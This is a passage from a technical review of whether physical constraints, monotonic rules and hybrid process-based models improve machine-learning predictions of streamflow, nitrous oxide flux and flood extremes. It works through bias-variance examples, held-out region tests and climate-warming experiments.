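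A sign is therefore right or wrong only for a particular list of inputs, and modelers should check it again whenever they add or remove an input. This is especially hard with financial ratios like those in the Polish data. For example, profit divided by assets equals profit margin (profit divided by sales) multiplied by sales divided by assets. If profit divided by assets is held fixed, a company with a higher profit margin must have lower sales relative to its assets, so it is no longer obvious that a higher margin means a lower risk of bankruptcy.

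### When a wrong rule still helps

Even a wrong rule can improve predictions when data are scarce. Apart from noise that no model can predict, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. If a rule adds a bias of $b$ and lowers the variance from $V$ to $V_c$, it helps only if

$$b^2 < V - V_c$$

More data make the variance smaller, so there is less of it for the rule to remove. The bias from a wrong rule stays.

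Suppose a modeler wants to estimate how much an input changes runoff. Each storm gives an independent estimate with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1 mm, so the average of $n$ storms has a variance of $1/n$ mm². To enforce a rule that the effect can't be negative, the modeler replaces any negative average with zero. The table gives the expected squared error for a true effect of +0.2 mm, where the rule is right, and −0.2 mm, where it is wrong.

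| Storms | No rule | Rule is right | Rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.040 |

A better score on a small dataset is poor evidence that a rule is true. With four storms, the wrong rule helps almost as much as the right one, because both rule out large negative effects that are only noise. The wrong rule starts to increase the error at 18 storms, and with 25 it makes the error about a quarter larger. With 400 storms, the wrong rule makes the error 16 times as large, while the right one makes no visible difference.

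Ramani and colleagues' results fit this account. The temperature rule reduced the typical error by 0.0205 on a logarithmic solubility scale for compounds whose training measurements conflicted with one another, about 18% of the cases, but by only 0.0018 on clean data. Both gains are small next to total errors of over 0.6. The rule improved stability more clearly, lowering the variance between models trained with different random seeds by 44% to 72%.

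### Choosing the strength of a penalty

With a soft constraint, the modeler can choose how much bias to accept. Otchere and Shields derive an approximate formula for the expected prediction error of a physics-informed network whose equation is wrong. In simplified notation, it is

$$\text{error} \approx \kappa\left(1 + \frac{d(\lambda)}{N}\right) + B(\lambda)^2$$

Here $\kappa$ is the variance of the measurement noise, $N$ is the number of measurements and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The quantity $d(\lambda)$ measures how much freedom the network still has to fit noise, and $B(\lambda)$ is the bias from the wrong equation. A heavier penalty reduces $d$ but increases the bias. The squared bias grows in proportion to $\lambda^2$ at first, then levels off once the network follows the equation almost exactly.

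The mountain catchment works the same way. Its true average flow is 850 mm a year, but the recorded water balance implies 800 mm. Suppose the measured flow varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 100 mm, and the modeler has $N$ years of measurements. Minimizing the earlier loss, with the average measured flow in place of 850 mm, gives a prediction with an expected squared error of

$$\frac{10{,}000/N + 2{,}500\,\lambda^2}{(1+\lambda)^2}$$

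The error is lowest when $\lambda = 4/N$. With one year of data, the best weight is 4 and the error is 2,000, compared with 10,000 from the measurements alone and 2,500 if the modeler enforces the recorded balance strictly. With 40 years of data, the best weight is 0.1 and the error is 227, barely better than the 250 from the measurements alone. Strict enforcement still gives an error of 2,500.

A well-chosen penalty works better than either extreme here, but choosing it requires knowing how wrong the equation is. Otchere and Shields acknowledge that modelers usually don't know this, and suggest choosing the penalty weight that gives the best predictions on held-out measurements. That weight should work well in the conditions those measurements cover, but other conditions may need a different one.

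### How fast the error falls with right and wrong physics

Marcondes (2026), in *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-Informed Statistical Learning via the Small-Ball Method*, calculates how much a physical equation can lower the upper bound on a model's error. The clearest results are for models that add up $q$ fixed functions, each multiplied by an adjustable coefficient. A linear equation constrains these coefficients so that only $k$ remain free. With $n$ measurements and a correct equation, the bound falls from a multiple of $\sqrt{q/n}$ to the same multiple of $\sqrt{k/n}$.

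For example, a polynomial in position and time, with powers up to nine of each, has 100 coefficients. The heat equation, which describes how heat spreads along a rod, leaves 10 of them free. This makes the error bound about 3.2 times smaller, and a model without the equation would need ten times as much data to reach the same bound.

A soft penalty achieves the same bound as strict enforcement if its weight is above a threshold that doesn't depend on the amount of data. This result assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss. Training can do that for these simple models, but it got stuck on the neural networks that Krishnapriyan and colleagues studied, so the failures they found don't conflict with the theory.

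A wrong equation helps only while its misfit is small compared with the uncertainty in the data. Marcondes measures the misfit by how much more the best available model violates the equation, in squared error, than the model that satisfies it most closely. The equation improves the bound only while the misfit is below some multiple of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of data points. If the misfit is fixed, collecting more data eventually removes the whole benefit, and the penalty's weight must then shrink toward zero or it will keep the model away from the truth. Halving the typical violation quadruples the amount of data at which the equation stops helping.

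With the right weight, the error bound for a model with a wrong equation is no worse than the bound for a model with no equation. But as in the catchment example, the right weight depends on a misfit the modeler doesn't know. The theory also compares upper bounds on error instead of actual errors. It applies to neural networks in which only the last layer is trainable, but not to ordinary ones.

Monotonic rules don't provide the same gain as a correct equation. An equation reduces the number of free coefficients, so in the heat example the bound stays 3.2 times smaller however much data the modeler collects. A monotonic rule generally limits the range of the coefficients without reducing their number. If the true effect is clearly in the required direction, a model fitted to a large dataset will already follow the rule, so imposing it won't change the fit.

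## Whether constraints help in unseen regions

Even a very large dataset can contain no records from the place where someone needs a prediction. Large parts of South America, Africa and Asia have few public streamflow records, so a flood model for a river there has to rely on what it learned elsewhere. Researchers test how well models predict in unseen regions in two ways, one much harder than the other.

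### Held-out sites and held-out regions

In the easier test, modelers leave randomly chosen sites out of training and then make predictions for them. Most of these sites still have training sites on every side, with similar weather, soils and vegetation. In the harder test, modelers leave out a whole region, so the nearest training site may be hundreds of kilometers away. *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions* (Feng, Beck and colleagues, 2023) compares the easier test to interpolation, which fills gaps between known points, and the harder one to extrapolation. The harder test is closer to the situation of a country without stream gauges.

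A model can do well in the first test without having learned how soil or vegetation affects runoff. Poudel and Steinschneider (2026), in *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models*, trained hybrid models on 80% of 531 American catchments and tested them on the rest. In each hybrid, a network sets the parameters of the HBV model from 30 attributes of the catchment, such as its clay content and forest cover. When they replaced these attributes with latitude and longitude, the median NSE on the held-out catchments fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. When they instead shuffled the attributes among the catchments, it fell to 0.47. The attributes apparently help mainly by indicating roughly where a catchment is.

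Latitude and longitude work as proxy inputs here. A network that gives each river roughly the same parameters as its neighbors can score well on randomly chosen rivers, but a held-out region has no nearby training rivers to base those parameters on. Poudel and Steinschneider did not hold out a region, so their experiment doesn't show how much worse the coordinates would do in one.

The held-out area also has to be large enough. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (2025), which concerns predicting where species live, describes blocks separated by at least the distance over which nearby sites resemble one another. It also describes environmental blocking, which groups sites by their conditions instead of their location, so a model might train on wet forests and be tested on dry grassland. Environmental blocking tests unfamiliar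 conditions more directly, but it can overlook geography. Spatial blocks alone can make a big difference, as they did for Kriuk's wildfire model.

### A penalty tested on an unfamiliar farm

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Predicting Nitrous Oxide Flux* (Yu, Dhaliwal and Chakraborty, 2026) reports both an ordinary test and a test on a distant site. Nitrous oxide is a greenhouse gas about 273 times as potent as carbon dioxide, and most emissions come from farming. Soils release almost none on most days, then a burst after rain or fertilizer, which makes emissions hard to predict. The data are 8,271 daily observations from four American farm sites, 78% of them from one site in Michigan.

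Their penalty uses equations from DayCent, a family of soil models. The equations add the gas released when microbes turn ammonium into nitrate to the gas released when microbes break nitrate down. For each training day, let $y$ be the measured emission and $p$ the emission according to the equations. As with the penalty in the mountain catchment, the prediction $\hat y$ with the lowest loss is a weighted average of the two:

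$$\hat y = \frac{y + \lambda p}{1+\lambda}$$

The penalty therefore has the same effect as training the network on a weighted average of the measurements and the values the equations give. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the weights are 59% for the measurement and 41% for the equations. If the measured emission is 30 grams of nitrogen per hectare and the equations give 10, the network trains toward about 22.

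The ordinary test used a random 20% of the observations from all four sites. In the harder test, Yu and colleagues trained the network on three sites and tested it on the fourth, Cook Agronomy Farm. The soil there is acidic, with a pH of 5.2 and 11% sand, while the other sites average 7.5 and 61%. They repeated the training ten times for each of 13 values of $\lambda$. Their score, $R^2$, has the same formula as the NSE. These are the average scores for some of the settings:

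| $\lambda$ | Ordinary test | Left-out farm | Standard deviation between runs, left-out farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.411 | −71.7 | 53.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.406 | −74.7 | 87.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.396 | −43.8 | 36.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.233 | −20.4 | 22.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.159 | −12.6 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 0.090 | −17.2 | 17.2 |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the farms used in training and raised it on the farm left out. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.7 improved the score on the left-out farm for nine of the ten random seeds, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in training. But a modeler who chose $\lambda$ by the ordinary test would have chosen 0, the second-worst of these settings for the left-out farm. Yu and colleagues could identify 0.7 as the best value only because they had measurements from that farm.

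Even the best average score, −12.6, is very poor. It means the squared errors are 13.6 times as large as those from predicting the farm's average emission every day. The best of the 130 individual runs scored only −0.9. A farmer without measurements wouldn't know the farm's average, but could use Cycles, the soil simulator that supplied most of the network's inputs. Cycles scored between −0.2 and −0.3 on this farm without any calibration. The penalty improved the network, but the network was still useless, and the simulator alone would have been the better choice.

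Yu and colleagues think even rough equations keep the network from making implausible predictions on unfamiliar soil. They may be right, but with errors this large, almost any method that pulled the predictions toward moderate values might have helped. They didn't compare the equations with a simple penalty for straying from the average emission in the training data, which would have been useful.

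The network could also learn little about acidic soil from the penalty. Soil pH is fixed at each site, so three training sites provide very few values, and the network can use them simply to tell the sites apart. The DayCent equations include an effect of pH, but Yu and colleagues computed the penalty only for days with measurements at the training sites. In principle they could have added simulated days on acidic soil, because computing $p$ requires no gas measurements.

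### Hybrid models in seven American regions

There is more evidence on streamflow. In their 2023 study, Feng and colleagues compared an LSTM with the HBV hybrids described earlier. They used 671 American catchments and reported scores for 531. For the easier test, they divided the catchments randomly into ten groups and held out one group at a time. For the harder test, they held out each of seven regions of the country in turn. The training and test data covered the same ten years, so only the location changed.

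They repeated the experiment with two weather datasets, Maurer and Daymet. These are the median NSE scores, using the hybrid in which two HBV parameters can change daily:

| Weather data | Model | Random held-out catchments | Held-out regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurer | LSTM | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Maurer | Hybrid | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Daymet | LSTM | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Daymet | Hybrid | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Both models did worse in held-out regions, but the LSTM's score fell by about 0.10 and the hybrid's by only 0.05 to 0.07. With Maurer data, the hybrid had been slightly worse than the LSTM but was clearly better in held-out regions.

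The difference was larger for trends over the ten years, such as whether a river's annual flow was rising or falling. The LSTM predicted trends in annual flow with an $R^2$ of 0.87 in random held-out catchments but only 0.64 in held-out regions, where the hybrid scored 0.88. For trends in high flows, the LSTM's $R^2$ dropped from 0.76 to 0.27, while the hybrid's stayed at about 0.77. Comparing the models only by daily NSE would miss most of this difference.

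The hybrid had no clear advantage in two of the seven regions, both in the middle of the country. One was the southern Great Plains, where both models did equally badly. Flash floods are common there, and much of the rock is karst, which lets water drain away underground. The hybrid's lead was largest in three regions with varied landscapes. Feng and colleagues suspect that the LSTM makes large errors when its training data lack such landscapes, but they say the reason is unclear.

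They also repeated the 2022 study's check on evaporation, which the hybrid had never trained on, using estimates from the MODIS satellite instrument. The median correlation was about 0.84 and the typical error was about 6.4 mm per eight days. Both figures were nearly the same for catchments in the training data, random held-out catchments and held-out regions.

This is a good sign, but the test is easier than it looks because evaporation follows the seasons almost everywhere. The hybrid starts from a temperature-based estimate of evaporative demand, which is available even in a held-out region, so much of the correlation could come from predicting more evaporation in summer. Feng and colleagues point out that the energy supply and the fixed equations also limit how far the hybrid's evaporation can stray.

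### Rivers on other continents

Feng, Beck and colleagues, in *Deep Dive into Hydrologic Simulations at Global Scale*, extended the comparison to 3,753 catchments around the world. They reported the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines errors in timing, average flow and variability. A perfect model scores 1, and always predicting the average flow scores about −0.41. The medians were:

| Test | LSTM | Hybrid |
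|---|---|---|
| Same catchments, other years | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Random held-out catchments | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| All of Europe held out | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| All of South America held out | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The LSTM did better when its training data included the same or nearby rivers, and the hybrid did better when the data left out a whole continent. The South American result is less convincing than the European one because it comes from the hybrid with fixed parameters. The version with daily parameters usually did better elsewhere but scored lower there, so someone choosing a model in advance could easily have picked the wrong hybrid.

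The LSTM outperformed the hybrid most in cold places. In tests on the training catchments in other years, it scored 0.81 in polar climates and the hybrid scored 0.62. HBV doesn't model glaciers, so it can't store ice for decades and release it in a warm summer. Like other models that conserve mass, it also can't correct for snow that gauges miss. An LSTM can learn to compensate for both problems. Feng and colleagues didn't report a test with all polar catchments held out, but a hybrid that doesn't model glaciers will have the same limitation in new regions.

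A different research group also found an advantage for models with built-in hydrology. *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) combines several hydrological models with a simple kind of neural network. In basins outside the training region, the combined model predicted more accurately than an LSTM, and its errors varied less. But its accuracy depended on the training region. One version did noticeably worse when it trained mostly on snowy basins and then predicted rivers in milder climates.

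### How much of the lead comes from the physics

Besides including physics, the hybrids of Feng and colleagues average 16 parallel copies of HBV, while the LSTM they were compared with was a single network. Averaging helps almost any model, because errors that differ between copies partly cancel. When Poudel and Steinschneider tested hybrids on random held-out catchments, going from one copy of HBV to 16 raised the median NSE from 0.54 to 0.63 with a simple network setting the parameters, and from 0.59 to 0.62 with an LSTM setting them. These gains of 0.03 to 0.09 are about as large as the hybrid's lead of 0.04 to 0.07 in held-out regions.

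Averaging can't fully explain the hybrids' advantage, because LSTMs can be averaged too. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling differentiable process-based and data-driven models with diverse meteorological forcing datasets*, trained an LSTM and a hybrid on each of three weather datasets. In held-out regions, the hybrids did better than LSTMs trained on the same weather data, and averages of hybrids did better than averages of LSTMs.

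Adding three hybrids to an average of three LSTMs raised the median NSE from 0.808 to 0.818 on the training catchments in other years. Adding hybrids gave gains of 0.02 to 0.03 for random held-out catchments, and raised the score from 0.656 to 0.701 in held-out regions. The benefit grew as the training sites got farther away, which would be hard to explain if it came only from averaging more models.

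The LSTM may owe part of this growth to correcting errors in rainfall data. A correction learned in one mountain range helps with other rivers in the same range but may make predictions worse in a region where the error is different. Li and colleagues found signs that the LSTM makes such corrections, since the rivers where it beat the hybrid also tended to be those where combining weather datasets improved the hybrid. They think these corrections may not carry over to new regions.

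A second explanation, from Feng and colleagues, is that the hybrid's network has to learn a simpler relationship, which may transfer better. An LSTM can combine facts about a catchment with the weather in almost any way at every step, but in the hybrid those facts can affect the flow only through HBV's parameters. When they left a region out of training, the hybrid still assigned its catchments broadly similar parameters.

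Tighter constraints don't always transfer better. In the American regions, the hybrid with parameters that varied daily beat the one with fixed parameters, 0.59 to 0.56 with Maurer data and 0.62 to 0.60 with Daymet. *Physics-Informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events* (2026) also found that letting more parameters vary did not hurt performance in new regions.

Kathryn Lawson and Chaopeng Shen, who co-wrote the American, global and averaging studies, disclose in the two journal articles that they have financial interests in HydroSapient, a company that could benefit from hybrid models. This is no reason to dismiss the results, but more comparisons by other groups would be valuable, particularly ones that give the LSTM and the hybrid the same inputs and the same amount of averaging.

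### Monotonic rules in held-out regions

Very few studies have tested whether monotonic rules help boosted trees in unseen regions. Kriuk's wildfire experiment appears to be the only published comparison of trees trained with and without such rules and tested on separate geographic blocks. The rules gave no reliable gain at any block size. This result is weak evidence about monotonic rules in general, because the weather inputs added little in distant blocks.

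The hybrid results don't fill this gap, because HBV fixes how snow, soil and groundwater exchange water, while a rule that more rain never lowers the flow fixes only the direction of one effect. Such a rule will probably help less in a new region, since an unconstrained input like latitude can still distort the model's predictions, and a tree's prediction stays flat once local rainfall exceeds the tree's highest rainfall threshold.

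A monotonic rule could help where a coincidence in the training region had reversed an effect, as with the storms on rock and sand. Without the rule, a model might carry that reversal into a new region. A fair test would hold out whole regions, compare the same tree model with and without the rule, and repeat the comparison with coordinates removed from the inputs. The remaining inputs would still need to improve predictions in the held-out regions.

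### More varied training sites as an alternative

Nearing and colleagues would probably respond that the LSTM simply needs data from more kinds of places. The American experiment supports this up to a point. Models trained on 90% of the catchments in the random test and about 86% on average in the regional test, so the amount of data hardly changed. Yet the LSTM's median NSE was 0.10 to 0.11 higher when some of the training catchments were near the test catchments, a larger gain than the 0.04 to 0.07 from replacing the LSTM with a hybrid with built-in physics in the held-out regions.

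This is even clearer in the farm data. When the training data included Cook Agronomy Farm, one run of the network without a penalty scored 0.33 there, compared with an average of −72 when the farm was left out. Some of that improvement came from training on measurements taken close in time to the test days, but no penalty setting improved the score nearly as much.

More varied training data from other regions may also reduce the need for physics. When both models trained only on American rivers, the hybrid's Kling–Gupta efficiency was 0.09 to 0.12 higher than the LSTM's in held-out American regions. When they trained on rivers from several continents, its lead was 0.06 in Europe and 0.03 in South America. The smaller lead is consistent with varied data gradually replacing the constraint, but it is weak evidence because the test regions and weather data also differed.

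Extra information about the same rivers is a poorer substitute. Li and colleagues also trained a single LSTM on all three weather datasets at once. It did very well on familiar rivers (median NSE about 0.80) but much worse in held-out regions. Better descriptions of each catchment do help in the easier test, which holds out random catchments. In *Better data or better architecture?*, Heudorfer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) raised the best LSTM score on that test from 0.69 to 0.726, mostly by adding information derived from satellite images. They concluded that better data matters more than a better network design, but they didn't hold out whole regions.

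A direct test would be to train an LSTM and a hybrid on a growing number of varied rivers and compare them in the same held-out region each time. If the hybrid's lead disappeared as rivers were added, that would show that varied training data can substitute for the physics. No published study seems to have run this test.

In existing studies, built-in physics makes little difference, or lowers accuracy slightly, when training sites surround the new one. It helps more when the training data leave out a whole region, provided that the equations include the processes that matter there. The improvement is usually modest and doesn't guarantee a usable model, as the nitrous oxide predictions show. This evidence comes mainly from full catchment models, not from single rules.

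Streamflow modelers can combine LSTMs and hybrids. In Li and colleagues' experiments, averages that included both had a higher median NSE than averages of either kind alone, both on rivers used in training and in held-out regions.

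## Whether constraints help under unseen conditions

Conditions can also be new on a river the model was trained on, when a storm is larger than any on record or the climate warms. Predicting an extreme flood mostly means extending the learned relationship between rain and flow to higher values. Warming also changes how the inputs relate to one another, because air temperature can rise by several degrees while sunshine stays about the same.

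### Keeping rare floods out of training

In *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame and colleagues estimated how rare each year's largest flow was on 498 American rivers. They trained the models only on years whose largest flow had at least a 20% chance of being equaled or exceeded in any one year (a return period of five years or less), and tested them on years with rarer floods. They left at least a year between training and test years because the LSTM uses the previous 365 days of weather.

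They compared an ordinary LSTM, the mass-conserving LSTM, the conceptual model SAC-SMA and the US government's National Water Model, which simulates soil, vegetation and river channels in more detail. In an ordinary test for comparison, the training years included floods of every size. These are the median scores, with all test years between 1996 and 2014:

| Model | NSE, ordinary test | NSE, rare floods left out | Error in highest 2% of flows, ordinary test | Error in highest 2% of flows, rare floods left out |
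|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −7% | −17% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | −13% | −24% |
| SAC-SMA | 0.63 | 0.66 | −16% | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −13% | −20% |

The NSE rose in the flood years, but it can rise even when prediction errors grow, because the variance of the flow is also larger in wet years. If the squared errors double while the variance triples, an NSE of 0.70 becomes 0.80. The last two columns show the difficulty of predicting floods better. Every model underestimated high flows more in the flood years, and the LSTM's underestimate more than doubled.

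Both networks kept a higher NSE than the two conventional models outside their training data, although many hydrologists had expected a network without physical equations to fail there. Adding conservation of mass made almost no difference to the NSE in the ordinary test and lowered it by 0.04 when the rare floods were left out of training. If built-in knowledge were most useful in unfamiliar conditions, it should have raised the NSE in the second case.

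Hoedt and colleagues found that the mass-conserving network underestimated high flows slightly less than the ordinary one. Frame and colleagues point out that this measure varies a lot from one test period to another, and that Hoedt and colleagues' test didn't separate floods that resembled the training data from those that didn't.

The comparison with the National Water Model is less controlled than the others. Government staff had calibrated that model on the years 2009 to 2013, including any extreme floods in those years, and Frame and colleagues couldn't recalibrate it. This may be why the National Water Model predicted the peaks of floods with return periods of 25 to 100 years slightly better than the LSTM did.

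The floods in this test were also new only for their own rivers. Both networks trained on all the rivers together, so a flow that broke the record on a dry river could be routine, relative to catchment area, on a wet one in the training data. SAC-SMA was fitted to each river separately, so it couldn't learn from the others. The experiment is therefore a good test of how well the networks predict rare floods in a country with many gauges, but a weaker test of how well they predict flows larger than any in their training data.

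### Why an LSTM has a ceiling

An ordinary LSTM can't predict flows above a certain size, no matter how much rain falls. Its final layer computes

$$\hat y = b + \sum_k w_k h_k, \qquad h_k = o_k \tanh(c_k)$$

where $c_k$ is the content of memory cell $k$, $o_k$ is a gate between 0 and 1, and the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ stay the same after training. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so $h_k$ always lies between those values. The prediction therefore can't exceed

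$$b + \sum_k |w_k|$$

With three cells, weights of 20, −10 and 30 mm a day and a constant of 5, the highest possible prediction is 65 mm a day. A storm twice as large as any on record might fill the cells further, but it could not raise the prediction above 65 mm a day.

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, calculated that an LSTM trained without rare floods could predict at most 83.9 mm a day. Its highest actual prediction was 78.9 mm. A few of the largest floods in the data were between 200 and 400 mm a day.

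The ceiling mattered most in the wet Pacific Northwest. Among the ten rivers there with the worst errors for floods rarer than once in 100 years, seven had floods above the ceiling. Leaving large floods out of training probably made the problem worse, because training sets the weights and therefore the ceiling. Training on every available flood, as a forecaster would, should raise the ceiling but wouldn't remove it. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues consider the ceiling a serious drawback when engineers design for events such as a 1,000-year flood.

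A monotonic rule wouldn't remove the ceiling either, because it permits a flat prediction. Conservation of mass does remove it, because the model can't lose the excess water and its stores have no upper limit.

The mass-conserving LSTM's lower score on rare floods is consistent with this, because the ceiling affects only the few rivers whose floods exceed it, while the median NSE describes a typical river. Conservation also doesn't determine when the water leaves, or how much goes to the trash cell instead of the river.

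### Hybrids on the largest floods

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the flood test with the hybrid design of Feng and colleagues, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of 16 copies of HBV. They compared it with an average of five LSTMs and with HBV alone, fitted to each river separately. They trained on 9,489 of the 18,054 years of records from 531 rivers, tested on 3,429, and discarded the rest to keep the training and test data separate.

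Over all the test years, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone. But most days in a flood year have no flood, so the study also compared the predictions for 17,580 separate peaks. The LSTM had slightly smaller errors for floods with return periods of up to 25 years. For rarer floods, the LSTM and the hybrid did about equally well, and they differed less than copies of the same model with different random starting weights did.

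Among the 531 highest flows in the data, the hybrid predicted higher peaks than the LSTM and had slightly lower errors. But every model still underestimated the most extreme floods. Typical errors for floods rarer than once in 50 years were close to 60%, too large for any of the models to be reliable.

The hybrid has no ceiling, so its underestimates have other causes. One is that HBV passes water through stores that release a fixed share of their contents each day. If 200 mm of water enters a store that releases 30% a day, only 60 mm leaves on the first day and 42 mm on the second. On hard, dry ground, much more of the water might run straight into the river. HBV has no fast route for this water, which probably also explains why the LSTM did better in the dry central United States.

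In principle, the LSTM inside the hybrid could compensate by changing HBV's parameters during a storm. But in the heaviest storms, the parameter controlling how much water goes toward runoff reached the limit of its allowed range. A wider range, or an extra route for fast runoff, might help.

The other cause is missing water. During two of the largest floods, both in Oregon, more water left the catchment than the records show entering it. Rain gauges may have missed some of it, or the flood may have included melted snow from earlier weeks that HBV failed to store and release correctly. If the gauges recorded too little rain, the hybrid has the same problem as a mass-conserving model of the mountain catchment. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suggest letting the hybrid rescale the recorded rain, which would relax strict conservation.

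### Warming in California

Predictions for a future climate cannot yet be compared with observations. In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) instead check how a model responds when they warm the air and leave the rain and snow unchanged. The warming test in *HydroTuring* follows the same logic.

They had first tried this two years earlier on 15 watersheds that drain into California's Central Valley. Warmer air evaporates more water, so with the same precipitation, total flow over several years should fall unless melting glaciers add water. They trained an LSTM and fitted three process-based models to the same watersheds, then raised every temperature in a ten-year record by 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C.

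The LSTM had an average NSE of 0.86 on the unmodified record, and the best process-based model, SAC-SMA, had 0.79. With warming, all three process-based models predicted less total flow in every watershed, but the LSTM predicted more in six of the 15. On the Feather River, the process-based models predicted a drop of between 16 and 26 mm of flow a year for each degree of warming, while the LSTM predicted a slight increase. The LSTM did correctly predict the seasonal shift, with more flow in winter and less in summer as more precipitation fell as rain instead of snow and the snow melted earlier.

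Testing the LSTM on past warm years would probably not have revealed the problem. When trained on the 15 coldest years and tested on the ten warmest, it still had an average NSE of 0.79. Klemeš recommended this kind of differential test, but natural differences between years are a poor substitute for a lasting rise of 4 °C.

The two researchers thought it unlikely that the LSTM was right. If snow melts in winter instead of spring, more of the water might reach the river before the summer heat can evaporate it, but measurements in the western United States link warming to less runoff from the same precipitation. A larger LSTM also predicted more flow in parts of southern California and Arizona with little or no snow, where earlier melting can't explain the increase.

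They then tried to correct the LSTM with help from the process-based models. In one version, the LSTM had to predict evaporation as well as streamflow. It reproduced SAC-SMA's evaporation almost perfectly, with an average NSE of 0.98, and predicted more evaporation in warmer air, but nothing in the network required the extra evaporation to reduce streamflow. The number of watersheds where flow rose barely changed, and adding soil moisture as a third output increased it.

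In another version, the LSTM received a process-based model's evaporation as an input. With SAC-SMA's evaporation, flow no longer rose with warming in any watershed. With evaporation from either of the other two models, it rose in more watersheds than before. SAC-SMA's seasonal pattern of evaporation was the closest to satellite estimates, so the quality of the process-based model probably mattered.

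More varied training data also helped. An LSTM trained on 531 watersheds across the United States predicted more flow with warming in only 27 of them, or 5%. All 27 were in the West, and 17 had some permanent snow or ice, although often very little. Warming can realistically raise flow for a time where there is enough ice. The low share of watersheds with predicted increases supports Nearing and colleagues' view that a network can learn how a warmer river behaves from rivers that are already warm.

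### Two formulas for evaporation around the Great Lakes

The California test checked only whether flow rose or fell. The 2024 study of 212 watersheds around the Great Lakes and the Ottawa River also examined the size of the change. That size depends on potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that would evaporate, including through plants, if the supply were unlimited.

Hydrologists can estimate this quantity in several ways. The Hamon formula uses only temperature and the length of the day:

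$$\text{PET} = 1.2 \times 29.8 \times H \times \frac{e_{\text{sat}}(T)}{T+273.2}$$

$H$ is the number of daylight hours, $T$ is the temperature in °C, and $e_{\text{sat}}$ is the pressure of water vapor in saturated air, which rises steeply with temperature. The Priestley–Taylor formula also includes the energy available for evaporation:

$$\text{PET} = 1.1 \times \frac{\Delta(T)}{\Delta(T)+\gamma} \times \frac{R_n}{\lambda}$$

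$R_n$ is the net radiation, $\lambda$ is the energy needed to evaporate water, $\Delta(T)$ is the slope of the saturation curve, and $\gamma$ is nearly constant. Here, temperature acts mainly through a fraction that can't exceed 1.

The two formulas give similar results for the past because sunny seasons are also warm. They diverge if only the temperature rises. Warming a 10 °C day by 4 °C raises the Hamon estimate by 28%, but the Priestley–Taylor estimate by only about 10% near sea level if net radiation stays the same. Earlier research found that formulas based on temperature alone exaggerate the effect of warming.

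To test what the models had learned, Wi and Steinschneider trained each one twice, once with each formula's estimates among its inputs, and then raised the air temperature in the inputs by 4 °C. A model that has learned how evaporation removes water should predict a smaller loss of flow with the Priestley–Taylor estimates, whereas one that relies on temperature itself will predict a similar loss with both.

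The three process-based models predicted that average flow would typically fall by 17% to 25% with the Hamon estimates, but by only 6% to 9% with Priestley–Taylor. The LSTM predicted about the same fall with both formulas, and its median with Priestley–Taylor was 20%. It had learned to use temperature as a proxy for potential evapotranspiration and continued to do so after the relationship between the two had changed.

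Conservation of mass alone didn't solve this. The mass-conserving LSTM also responded too little to the choice of formula, because it can send any amount of water to its trash cell. Wi and Steinschneider therefore limited this loss to potential evapotranspiration, and returned any excess to the river:

$$\text{flow}_t = \sum_{k \ne \text{trash}} h_{k,t} + \max(0,\; h_{\text{trash},t} - \text{PET}_t)$$

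If the trash cell releases 6 mm on a day when potential evapotranspiration is 4 mm, the extra 2 mm becomes streamflow. Of the three networks trained on the Great Lakes data, only the one with this limit predicted much smaller losses with Priestley–Taylor, and it closely followed the process-based models with both formulas.

The limit reduced accuracy only slightly. On watersheds and years outside the training data, the median NSE was 0.68 for the ordinary LSTM, 0.65 for the mass-conserving one and 0.66 for the version with the limit. The process-based models, using parameters from nearby watersheds, scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

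The limit also made the water in the trash cell look more like real evaporation. Without it, the mass-conserving network sometimes discarded two to five times as much water in a day as a satellite-based dataset estimated had evaporated. With the limit, such large errors almost disappeared. This check isn't fully independent, because the dataset and the networks in this comparison all use the Priestley–Taylor formula.

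The limit also assumes that a watershed loses no water to deep groundwater or to canals that carry it to another basin. Wi and Steinschneider consider this reasonable for the fairly flat, humid watersheds around the Great Lakes, but it could be wrong in a dry region with heavy irrigation.

### What more training data did not fix

The LSTM trained on 531 American watersheds mostly predicted the right direction of change but got the size wrong. For 29 watersheds around the Great Lakes, it predicted that 4 °C of warming would typically lower average flow by about 25%, compared with 20% for the LSTM trained only on the Great Lakes region.

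To find out why, Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of American watersheds with almost the same precipitation. Watersheds 4 °C warmer than their match had about 20% less flow on average and about 20% more potential evapotranspiration, but they also received about 9% more sunlight. If the air warms by 4 °C and sunlight stays the same, potential evapotranspiration rises by only 9% to 14%. The LSTM seems to have treated a warmer northern watershed as if it also received the stronger sunlight of a southern one.

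Adding more American watersheds might not help much, because most warm places are also sunny. The training data would need places or periods in which temperature and sunlight vary separately. The comparison between the two LSTMs is also imperfect, because the national one used different weather data and received radiation and humidity instead of an estimate of potential evapotranspiration.

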